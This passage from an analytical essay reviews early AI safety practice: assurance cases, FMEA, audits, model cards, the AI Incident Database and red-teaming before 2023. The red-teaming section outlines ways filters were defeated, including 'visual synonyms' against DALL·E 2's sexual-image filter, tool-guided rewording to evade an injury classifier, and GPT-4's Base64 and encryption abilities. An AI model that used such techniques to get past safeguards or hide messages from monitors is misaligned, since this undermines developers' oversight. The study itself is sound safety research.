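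This explains quite well why GPT-3 had no assurance case, but not why GitHub Copilot had none. Copilot had a defined use, and the Codex team had already listed hazards, controls and ways to verify the controls, so much of the material for an assurance case existed.

Even for GPT-3, a developer could have made a worst-case argument that the model was too weak to cause a certain kind of harm in any setting, rather than showing that it was safe in one setting. OpenAI's team reasoned in much this way when it rated the misuse of Codex for weapons as "improbable" because the model could handle only narrow tasks. This argument would have been easiest to make for the weaker models built before 2023.

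### Did the two communities read each other?

Some assurance researchers think the problem was a lack of contact between the safety and machine-learning communities. Burton complained in 2022 that the safety community had described processes and argument structures without detailing the evidence they needed. Machine-learning researchers, he said, had improved single properties of models without showing whether the result would be safe enough. He called on the two communities to work more closely together. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) still found that AI engineers were often unaware of the principles of dependable systems.

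Safety engineers seem to have read AI safety research more than AI safety researchers read safety engineering. Burton and colleagues cited both *Concrete Problems* and Varshney in 2017, within about 18 months of publication, and Burton's 2022 table lists "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift" among the causes of errors. DeepMind's safety team adopted the word "assurance" in 2018 but not the practice of building assurance cases.

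Alignment researchers had opportunities to learn about the method. York researchers published patterns for assurance arguments at the SafeAI workshop in 2020, and the Fraunhofer group presented its two lines of argument at AISafety in 2021. Researchers from DeepMind and Cambridge's existential-risk centre had taken part in earlier meetings of these two series in 2019. OpenAI had a more direct connection, since Khlaaf worked there in the year her safety-case templates came out and had co-written a 2020 report on verifiable claims with several of its staff.

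Ignorance may explain the absence of assurance cases in the field as a whole, but it is a poor explanation for OpenAI. For general-purpose models, the lack of a defined use is the better explanation. Neither explains why nobody published an assurance case for Copilot. A simpler reason may be that nobody required one, whereas developers of self-driving cars had standards to meet.

### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"

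Bloomfield and Rushby conclude in their position paper that developers should assure the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI", and should stop trying to align opaque models. Their approach starts from an application. If a company uses a model to plan deliveries, engineers can list what might go wrong, work out how dependable the whole system has to be, and treat the model as an untrusted black box. A separate component, called a guard, checks the model's outputs. For a delivery plan, the guard could be ordinary software that rejects any route too long for the driver's legal hours.

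Developers of the most advanced models have taken a different approach. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen proposed four kinds of argument for such systems. A developer could argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Later that year, researchers including staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute published a template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

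Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the model as untrusted and relying on safeguards around it, and an argument from controls takes much the same approach. They also call worst-case analysis "plausible" for foundation models, though they would add a range of representative everyday applications. They mainly object to arguments that rest on the model's own good behaviour or on tests such as red-teaming, which they think provide very little confidence.

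Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best when somebody controls the application. They admit that it is hard to specify a correct answer for a general assistant, and that harm may come from the model's capabilities rather than from a failure. A person who wants help with a biological weapon has chosen the application and will not write an assurance case for it, so the claim has to be about the model and the safeguards its developer provides. Bloomfield and Rushby count such misuse among the near-term dangers that policy should address first. They give less priority to existential risks, such as an AI takeover of society, partly because they believed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence was remote. Someone who rejects that forecast has less reason to accept their priorities, but can still accept what they say about guards and hazards.

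Most of the work before 2023 is at level 3 of the five levels, including both worked arguments with numbers. The SMIRK case reaches the bottom of level 4 if a simulated demonstrator counts as a real system. Nearly all of this work came from the assurance community, so it is evidence that the method was available (P3), but not that the alignment community or the AI companies used it.

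## Audits, documentation, risk registers and incident reports, 2018–2022

Most assurance cases for machine learning came from outside the AI companies. But between 2018 and 2022, staff at Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI helped develop or propose practices that were lighter than assurance cases and already used in other industries. As company staff, they belong to the population P2 is about.

| Practice | Where it came from | Question it helps to answer |
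|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data and models | Electronics | What is this part suitable for? |
| Internal audit | Finance, with tools from aerospace and medical devices | Did the team build the system the way the company says it should? |
| Risk register | Corporate internal auditing | What could go wrong, and who has to deal with it? |
| Incident database | Aviation and computer security | What has gone wrong before? |

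For the imaginary model that ranks hospital patients, the documentation would record that the training data came only from adults. An auditor would check whether anyone had tested the model on children before launch. The risk register would name the person who has to fix the problem, and an incident database might show that a similar model had failed at another hospital.

### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

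In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because no real capacitor behaves exactly like the textbook ideal, and a small difference may be harmless in one circuit but serious in another. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same documentation for the datasets that developers use to train and test models. They argued that bias in a dataset, like a fault in a capacitor, can affect everything built on it.

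Gebru and colleagues' datasheet is a set of questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people may use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One question is whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that the creators could still change their plans. For the same reason, they did not want software to fill in the answers. They also warned that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

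The researchers changed the form after trials at two large American technology companies. Product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers deleted that section and moved the questions into the others. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly whether the dataset complied with regulations with questions about relevant facts. This probably got more answers from the teams, but it left readers to work out whether a dataset broke the law.

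Researchers at Google then proposed model cards, which do the same for trained models. A model card describes what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. A team at IBM proposed "FactSheets" for AI services. The team included Kush Varshney, who had earlier matched four engineering strategies to machine learning. In the title of their paper, they called FactSheets supplier's declarations of conformity, a term from product regulation for a manufacturer's statement that a product meets certain requirements.

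One weakness in the comparison with electronics is that AI developers had no equivalent of the international standards for manufacturing and testing electronic components. Electronic datasheets complement these standards, many of which come from a body that claims close to 20,000 contributing experts. A buyer can therefore compare two capacitors whose manufacturers ran the same tests. AI developers chose their own tests, so two model cards could be impossible to compare even if both were honest.

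### An internal audit designed at Google

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrowed from safety engineering more thoroughly than any other work in these years. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and non-profit groups.

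Outside researchers had already audited AI products. One well-known study found that three commercial gender-classification programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33 per cent of darker-skinned women. Such audits usually come after launch, when the product may already have done harm, and outsiders seldom see the training data. Raji and colleagues wanted employees to audit a product while their coworkers were still building it. Their process has five stages, and they said it had to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

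| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify what the system is for and whom it could affect | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built it and how, and begin the FMEA | Map of the people involved, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and find the gaps | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Try to trigger the failures that the FMEA has identified | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
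| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and recommend what to do | Final risk analysis, plan for reducing the risks, audit report |

Most of these documents have counterparts in other industries. The checklist and the FMEA come from aerospace. The auditors' interviews with developers resemble financial auditors' methods. The whole set of records follows the "design history file" that makers of many medical devices must keep. That file includes a hazard analysis, which they update as they discover new risks.

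Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit process with an invented consultancy and two invented clients. One client makes photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the booth would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where a straight face is expected in formal photographs, although the worst outcome had seemed to be a dissatisfied customer. The remedies include more varied training data and leaving the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on.

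The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. False alarms would overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a child may die if the tool misses a case. The audit might lead the consultancy to delay or cancel this project.

The photo booth example also shows how an error in documentation can mislead an auditor. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The paper lists 85.8 per cent of the faces in CelebA as darker-skinned and 14.2 per cent as lighter-skinned, but the figures seem to be swapped, since most of the faces are light-skinned. An engineer who believed them and followed the audit's advice to add people from underrepresented groups would add more lighter-skinned faces, which could make the problem worse.

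The process can produce unwelcome findings, but three things limit its power. First, the auditors measure a product against the company's own principles, which are often vague. Second, they have no fixed threshold for acceptable risk. Raji and colleagues, who noted that safety engineers usually set one, hoped that the field of ethics could develop something similar. The 2022 decision grid for Codex did have such thresholds. Third, the auditors work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this conflict and pointed out that internal audits in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals are only one part of a wider system of required checks.

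Raji and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in production-scale AI models or products, which is direct evidence for P2. Eight of them worked at Google, one of the largest developers of such products, so they were well placed to have heard of an example, at least within the company. But the statement covers only ethical risks, so it doesn't rule out an FMEA of a self-driving car's brakes.

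### How FMEA scoring works

An FMEA begins with a list of a system's functions or the steps of a process. For each one, analysts write down how it could fail, what would happen, why it might happen and what would reveal it. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 in three ways and multiply the scores:

$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D,$$

where RPN is the "risk priority number", $S$ is the severity of the effect, $O$ is how often the cause is likely to occur, and $D$ is the detection score. In standard use, a high $D$ means that the failure is hard to detect, so a higher score always means a higher priority.

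For the model that ranks hospital patients, part of the table might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure | $S$ | $O$ | $D$ | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks an urgent patient with unusual symptoms too low | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The model ranks patients with minor injuries too high | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 |
| The model stops and shows no ranking | 5 | 6 | 1 | 30 |

The team should deal with the unusual symptoms first, even though they cause the rarest of the three failures, because nurses who see the ranking have no reason to suspect a mistake. If nurses checked every low-ranked patient against a list of warning signs, $D$ might fall from 8 to 4 and the RPN to 108, without changing the model.

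The detection scale is easy to reverse by mistake. In their summary of FMEA, Rismani and colleagues describe it as running from the least to the most likely detection, but still treat a higher RPN as a higher risk. Reversing the detection scores in the hospital's table would give RPNs of 81 for the unusual symptoms, 196 for the minor injuries and 300 for the model that stops, so the hospital would start with the one failure that everybody notices.

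Multiplying the scores can also mislead, because they are rankings, not measurements. A failure scored 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection has a risk priority number (RPN) of 50. So does one scored 1, 10 and 5, but a hospital should not treat a rare death like a frequent nuisance.

The detection score is especially useful for machine learning, because a wrong or biased output often looks like a good one. Unfortunately, the chart of ethical risks in the Google audit combines only likelihood and severity. An auditor who relied on the chart instead of the full FMEA would miss the detection score that made the unusual symptoms the hospital's first priority.

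### Risk registers and the missing owner

In their review of other industries, Raji and colleagues also described how internal auditors build a risk register in fields that aren't heavily regulated. The auditors go through a process with the product team, ask at each step what could go wrong, and record the answers. The nearest equivalent in the audit the paper proposes is the plan for reducing risks, which auditors and engineers write together.

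A register also has to name an owner for each risk, which would have been difficult at many AI companies. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that it was unclear whether the research team or the managers whose products relied on a product-testing dataset had to check that it was representative. Reviewers sometimes found a problem but had no authority to make anyone fix it. A programme manager described teams that tried to manage such risks without guidance and worried that they would be liable if they got it wrong. Neither paper reproduces a completed register for a real AI product, so the risk register remained the least developed of the four proposals.

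### The AI Incident Database

Aviation investigators distinguish an accident, in which people die or there is substantial damage, from an incident, which makes an accident much more likely. If the crew quickly put out a small fire in the cockpit, that is an incident, but if the fire burns them, it is an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) attributes the safety of air travel partly to the industry recording and studying both. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970.

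Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database at the Partnership on AI so that developers could learn from one another's failures. He modeled it partly on a public list of security flaws in software, which then had 141,076 entries. Like that list, the database gives each incident a number that anyone can cite.

According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), an incident in the database is any case in which an AI system is implicated in causing harm or nearly causing it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that anyone can submit a published report, which editors then review. One incident can have several reports. Incident 3, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 aircraft, had 18 by the time of McGregor's paper.

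The AI Incident Database had more than 1,000 reports in 2020. By September 2024 it had more than 3,300, from about 1,200 websites and other sources, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The number of incidents is smaller than the number of reports, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) puts it at 874 on 13 January 2025.

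McGregor wanted product managers, risk officers and engineers to search the database before a launch. A company adding automatic translation to a social network, for instance, could find the case of a man police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The company could not rule out such errors, but it could label the text as a machine translation. An analyst could also use the case as a row in an FMEA. The alignment researcher Roman Yampolskiy was among those who supplied cases, so this was one project to which both the alignment and accountability communities contributed.

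The AI Incident Database has no investigators like those in aviation, who examine the flight data, the equipment and the crew's actions after a crash. It collects what journalists and others have published, and by design leaves the analysis to its users. McGregor explained that this was because the Partnership's corporate and non-profit members often disagree. They once failed to endorse a competition for reducing bias in image recognition because some doubted that anyone should improve such technology for use on people at all.

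Relying on published reports also affects which cases the database includes. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that the database and its main rival draw mostly on news and trade media. A near miss that engineers notice and fix inside a company will seldom reach a newspaper, though such near misses are a large part of what people in aviation learn from. McGregor wrote that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational or both. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, especially as nobody has an equivalent of passenger miles to divide it by.

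### Ten recommendations to developers

The companies could have closed this gap by reporting their own failures, and a large group of researchers asked them to in April 2020. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, had 59 authors, ten of whom gave OpenAI as an affiliation. Others worked at Google, the Partnership on AI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Heidy Khlaaf was then at the safety assurance firm Adelard. With this mixture of people, the report was a good opportunity for safety engineering's methods to reach the alignment community and the companies. (Being an author meant having contributed, not agreeing with everything in it.)

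Brundage and colleagues thought that developers' ethical principles were of little use unless outsiders could check whether the developers followed them. They therefore looked for ways to support "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence. They made ten recommendations:

- Four concern institutions: research into outside audits, red-team exercises, payments to people who find bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents.
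- Three concern software: requirements for records that auditors can follow, research into how models reach their outputs, and tools that protect privacy.
- Three concern hardware: more secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power behind a project, and more computing power for academics.

Companies have a reason not to disclose incidents, because a company that reveals a failure suffers bad publicity while its competitors learn from it without that harm. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral organisation could collect incident reports in confidence and remove the names, and they recommended that companies commit publicly to sharing incidents regularly.

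The report explains what an assurance case is, credits the approach as an inspiration for its own, and suggests that outside auditors could build on the notations engineers use for such cases. But none of its ten recommendations is for developers to write assurance cases or carry out hazard analyses. On outside audits, it recommends only a task force to study how to conduct and pay for them.

The report describes the method correctly, so ignorance cannot explain this omission. Brundage and colleagues said they had concentrated on mechanisms in which they had expertise and for which a 2019 workshop had identified useful next steps. Khlaaf was the only author from Adelard, so expertise in assurance cases may have been scarce. They may also have thought developers would reject a demand for complete assurance cases, though they did not say so.

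### Eight interviews about hazard analysis

Two interview studies from 2022 give some idea of how much of this had reached everyday work. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people for half an hour each for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering. Only one described a formal, documented process that their company used to analyse hazards, and that person found it difficult to keep up with constant changes to the product.

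The obstacles were often mundane. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, and one company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it. One team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A participant had invented a method of hazard analysis, but the company that tried it found it too complicated for its schedule. The teacher taught students to draw fault trees but saw no sign that they used them afterwards. There were a few encouraging examples, such as a company that paid a bonus to employees who had warned of a failure that later happened.

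Martelaro and colleagues concluded that companies made little use of formal hazard analysis mainly because existing methods did not suit modern software development. Their interviews support weak incentives as an explanation at least as well. Formal processes were most common in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Other companies had little reason to spend time on them, and some avoided looking for hazards in case a written record made them liable.

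With only eight participants, the study cannot show how common any of this was. The researchers had approached 37 people and suspected that the subject was too sensitive for some of them. Two asked to see the questions in advance. Those who agreed to talk may have been more interested in hazard analysis than most, in which case finding only one formal process among them would be stronger evidence that such processes were rare. But a company with a thorough process might also have had lawyers who told its staff not to discuss it.

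### Thirty interviews about social and ethical risks

A larger study by Rismani and colleagues, from the summer of 2022, asked 30 people at six companies about social and ethical risks. The participants were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. Most interviews lasted an hour.

Four of the companies had formal teams or programmes for ethical review. Reviewers usually began by listing the people a system might harm, using published research and brainstorming about the best and worst outcomes. Engineers tested the system's accuracy and tried to provoke bad outputs. Other staff examined how a product team had worked and recommended improvements. A few participants noticed that the brainstorming resembled the early steps of FMEA.

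The reviews did not follow a set procedure, and some were optional. Participants had no agreed definition of a social or ethical risk, and one manager observed that sociologists looked for harms while engineers looked for failures. Findings could delay a launch, and product teams were rewarded for launching, so a team could accept that a problem was real and still not fix it.

In the second half of each interview, the lead author explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. She or he spent about five minutes explaining each method, and the participants then discussed it for ten. They liked the structure both methods offered. Several thought that FMEA paid too little attention to the people around a system. STPA did better here, though an ethicist warned that arrows between boxes are a poor substitute for understanding a society. Participants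 also wondered how either method would work for a language model with no particular use.

The main doubts were about the companies, not the methods. One product manager called the two methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of employee to use them. Others said they would need evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it.

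These reactions are weak evidence about the methods themselves. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and none completed an analysis. Fifteen minutes is too short to learn a technique that professionals practise for years. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts, so people sympathetic to formal methods may have been more likely to take part.

The study is better evidence about what companies were doing. Its participants were the people most likely to know whether their employer routinely ran an FMEA for social risks, and many had at least encountered something similar, but their accounts suggested that reviews were improvised. Andrew Smart of Google co-wrote both this study and the 2020 audit framework. Two and a half years after proposing FMEA for such audits, he and his colleagues were still asking practitioners for their first impressions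 of it. However, most participants worked at large multinational companies and lived in North America, and confidentiality limited what they could say.

### What became routine

Of these practices, documentation spread furthest. By January 2020, according to Gebru and colleagues, product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets, and academics had begun to publish them with new datasets. Google used a shorter datasheet for one of its image collections. Model cards also helped inspire OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.

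AI documentation served only part of the purpose that documentation serves in engineering. A developer choosing a model can read its card as an engineer reads the datasheet for a capacitor, to see whether the part suits the job. But neither a datasheet nor a model card needs to list the ways a finished product could hurt someone, and a company could publish either without letting it affect a launch decision. In the Google audit, the auditors were supposed to use these documents to plan tests and update the FMEA. The documents became common, but there is little public evidence that the audit did.

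The AI Incident Database also lasted. It still makes past failures easy to find, which is one purpose of the aviation system it was modelled on, but it never gained the power to investigate them. Regular reporting by companies would have needed the neutral organisation that Brundage and colleagues described, or a legal duty like those in aviation.

On the five-level scale of borrowing, the Google audit, the risk-register proposals and the ten recommendations are at level 3, because the publications describe or illustrate them without reporting a completed case. Datasheets, model cards and the AI Incident Database are at level 4, because people produced them for real datasets, models and failures, though as records rather than hazard analyses.

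## Red-teaming before 2023

Red-team exercises were among the ten recommendations of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. By the end of 2022, DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research (a non-profit alignment laboratory) had all red-teamed working models. P2 covers all four, so if red-teaming is one of safety engineering's methods, P2 is false for at least the last year of the period.

### From war games to chatbots

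Red-teaming dates from the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Computer security specialists similarly attack a company's network, with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. AI developers borrowed from both practices. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The attackers can be the developer's staff, outside experts or other AI models.

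A red team's success is harder to recognise when it tests an AI model than when it tests an organisation's security. A security team that tries to reach the payroll records either reaches them or doesn't, but one tester may find a chatbot's reply harmful while another finds it merely rude.

### A language model as the attacker

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues aimed to find such oversights before release without paying people to write every test.

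Their method, which they developed mainly at DeepMind, has three steps. A "red" language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier (a smaller model they trained to recognise offensive text) picks out the bad answers. The chatbot, which had 280 billion parameters (learned weights), gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the first half-million questions, or 3.7 per cent.

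Perez and colleagues then rewarded the red model for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40 per cent of the questions succeeded, but 78 per cent of all the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The red model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. The success rate of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many different weaknesses a chatbot has.

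Perez and colleagues also used the red model to test for particular harms. The chatbot repeated private material from its training data, gave out real hospital telephone numbers as its own, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply tended to lead to more. They suggested fixes such as removing certain examples from the training data and blocking certain phrases.

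Automation makes the attack much easier to repeat than one that depends on a particular person's ingenuity. But the classifier decides what counts as a failure, and if it can't recognise a kind of harm, more questions will not help. Perez and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to find every oversight. They also wrote that a test without failures would be evidence of low risk only for the kind of questions tested. By a standard formula, if $n$ independent questions produce no failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

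$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For half a million questions that is 6 in a million, but the figure doesn't cover questions that the red model would hardly ever write. Human attackers do write different questions. In an earlier dataset written by paid attackers, 36 per cent of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the red model's first batch.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

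For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, with four types of assistant at each size.

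| Type of assistant | How Anthropic made it | Effect of size on the harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Gave a language model one sample conversation | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Gave it 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | Generated 16 replies and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful | No clear trend, but the hardest type to attack overall |
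| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trained the assistant to give replies that the scoring model rates highly | Harder to attack as it grew |

The result for RLHF is the paper's best-known finding, but the trend appears only in the numbers from the scoring model. By the workers' own ratings, size made no clear difference for any type of model. Anthropic had trained the RLHF assistants to do well on that kind of score, so the larger ones may have been safer or just better at earning it. The assistants that used rejection sampling looked safe partly because they gave evasive answers.

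Anthropic had found in earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs that prompting with the 14 sample conversations was surprisingly effective at reducing toxic output. But the prompted assistants did no better than the plain ones against people who could adapt their attacks. This is good evidence for the value of red-teaming, since the fixed tests had made a weak safeguard look strong.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers decide. Three reviewers then re-rated how successful 1,000 of the attacks were. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Another team might well have counted a different number of successes in the same conversations.

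The attacks also reflected who made them. About 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of them, and some saved time by reusing one template with different words, since Anthropic paid by the task. To protect the workers, Anthropic encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate, which probably steered some of them away from the worst subjects. Self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics in the sample that reviewers labelled.

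Anthropic used the workers' choices between replies to train the scoring model, then used that model to build the two safer types of assistant. In this respect the exercise was part of the design process as well as a final test.

### A goal of no failures at all

Redwood Research set itself a much stricter target. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while a system is in use. The researchers had a language model continue a story by one sentence, and as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe they used any sentence that injured a character. A classifier scored each sentence and blocked the ones that seemed to describe an injury.

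In adversarial training, attackers look for cases that a model gets wrong, and researchers add these to its training data. Redwood did this in three rounds. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to catch. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce more examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

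After the training, finding a new failure took about twice as long. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But the training made no visible difference on ordinary text. In a test of 100,033 story snippets, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries.

Two misses in 2,447 is about 3.1 "nines" of reliability, the measure Hendrycks and Mazeika used the same year. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, or between 4 and 2.5 nines, so the test was too small to show whether one classifier was several times more reliable than another. A larger test could not easily have confirmed the original goal either. By the formula above, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million snippets without a miss, all labelled by people.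 For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues used the time needed to break the classifier as a substitute measure.

"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" also explains that much of the classifier's reliability came from strictness. The classifier rejected more than half of the sentences the story model proposed, which did little harm because the model could write another. A hospital alarm could not be that strict, because false alarms there do more harm.

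Redwood's researchers later judged that they had fallen well short of their goal, and regretted that their first announcement had been too positive. After publishing the paper, one of them took about 40 minutes to write a plainly violent passage with the tool that the final classifier accepted. They thought the contractors had mostly produced borderline cases because their instructions rewarded a low score rather than a serious injury. They also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack more than injuries in general.

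The explicit goal made this verdict possible. Without one, a doubling of the attack time could easily have passed for success.

### Outside testers for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4

OpenAI red-teamed its products. In February 2022, two months before it previewed DALL·E 2, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. They found harms including bias, harassment, misinformation and problems with copyright. OpenAI chose the researchers for their expertise in particular areas, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, whereas Anthropic did not know what its crowdworkers were expert in.

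At least one finding led OpenAI to strengthen the system's defences before release. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers got past the defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing.

The testers had also reported bias, but OpenAI opened the preview in April without solving it. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* later announced a technique for requests such as "firefighter" that specify neither race nor gender. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. According to a report listed in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that the system seemed to be quietly adding words such as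 "black" and "female" to people's requests. OpenAI does not seem to have published a rule that would explain why it fixed the sexual images first and left bias until later, though that order may have been reasonable because the preview was small.

When OpenAI tried to filter out sexual images as a safeguard, the model also produced fewer pictures of women in general. People who attack a filter naturally check whether it lets forbidden things through, and they may not notice what else it removes. An analyst who recalculates the hazard scores after each set of safeguards, as Khlaaf recommended, is more likely to notice such side effects.

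OpenAI's early users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. In July, Michigan Public (2022) quoted an OpenAI employee who said there were still "a lot of unknown unknowns" and that the company would invite more people as it gained confidence. OpenAI also cited growing confidence in its safety systems as a reason for that month's beta release. Growing confidence is a stopping rule only if somebody decides beforehand how much confidence is enough, and on what evidence.

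Outside testing of GPT-4 began in August 2022, about seven months before release, so the testers worked on versions earlier than the public one. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI prioritized experts in the natural sciences, in cybersecurity, and in whether a model could act on its own or seek power, which is a typical concern of the alignment community. Testers found that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which looks like gibberish to a person. In response, OpenAI built more tests of whether the model could encrypt a message that another model could decrypt. It also turned some of the testers' prompts into automated tests that it could rerun on later versions, much as software engineers keep tests for bugs they have fixed.

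Giving testers early access involves a trade-off. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a version without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, but not how the finished product will behave. Testing the finished product gives the most realistic results, but if the product is already public, those results come too late to prevent its release.

Ahmad and colleagues also describe OpenAI's preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex as groundwork for this outside testing. In the Codex hazard table, red-teaming was a way to check whether a particular control worked. With DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, it became a central part of OpenAI's public account of safety, but OpenAI published no hazard table showing which controls the testers should check. The staff overlapped, so the change was not due to new people who had never seen a hazard table.

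### Scope, records and stopping rules

The five exercises were much better at keeping records than at deciding when to stop.

| Exercise | Scope | Record | Stopping rule | Link to a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's chatbot | Offensive replies and several other chosen harms | Questions, replies and failure rates | A fixed number of questions | None reported |
| Anthropic's assistants | Whatever the workers thought of | A public dataset of the attacks | None reported | None reported, but the data trained safer assistants |
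| Redwood's story filter | Injury to a character | Labelled examples and attack times | A goal of no failures, which Redwood did not reach | None, because it was a research task |
| DALL·E 2 | Areas that matched the testers' expertise | A public summary of risks and safeguards | Growing "confidence" | At least one repair before release |
| GPT-4 | Areas that OpenAI chose, which testers could add to | A public system card | None known | New tests, but no known condition for release |

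Even Redwood's goal did not determine when the project ended. The team stopped because it expected to learn faster from simpler tasks.

Anthropic's researchers complained in 2022 that they had worked in isolation. They listed questions the field should settle together: who should attack a model, how to protect those people, what to tell them, how to analyse the data, and what counts as a successful attack. Governments have since tried to help. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order that defined AI red-teaming and a guide to red-teaming that Japan's AI Safety Institute published in September 2024.

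But a guide is not yet a standard that a company can fail to meet. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, still treats how and when to red-team, who should take part, and what to do with the results as open questions. It also asks who gets to define bad behaviour by a model. The last item on Anthropic's list also remains a research topic, judging by the title of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Ahmad and colleagues, who have an interest in presenting OpenAI's work favourably, concluded that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits set by someone other than the developer.

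### Is it a safety-engineering method?

There is a good practical case for counting red-teaming as a safety engineering method. Engineers have long tested things by trying to break them, and they have more reason to do so when nobody can read a system's workings, as the Codex team found. Unlike most assurance cases of the time, the 2022 exercises involved attacking models that companies were developing, recording what happened, reporting some embarrassing results and, for DALL·E 2, fixing a fault before the public could use the system.

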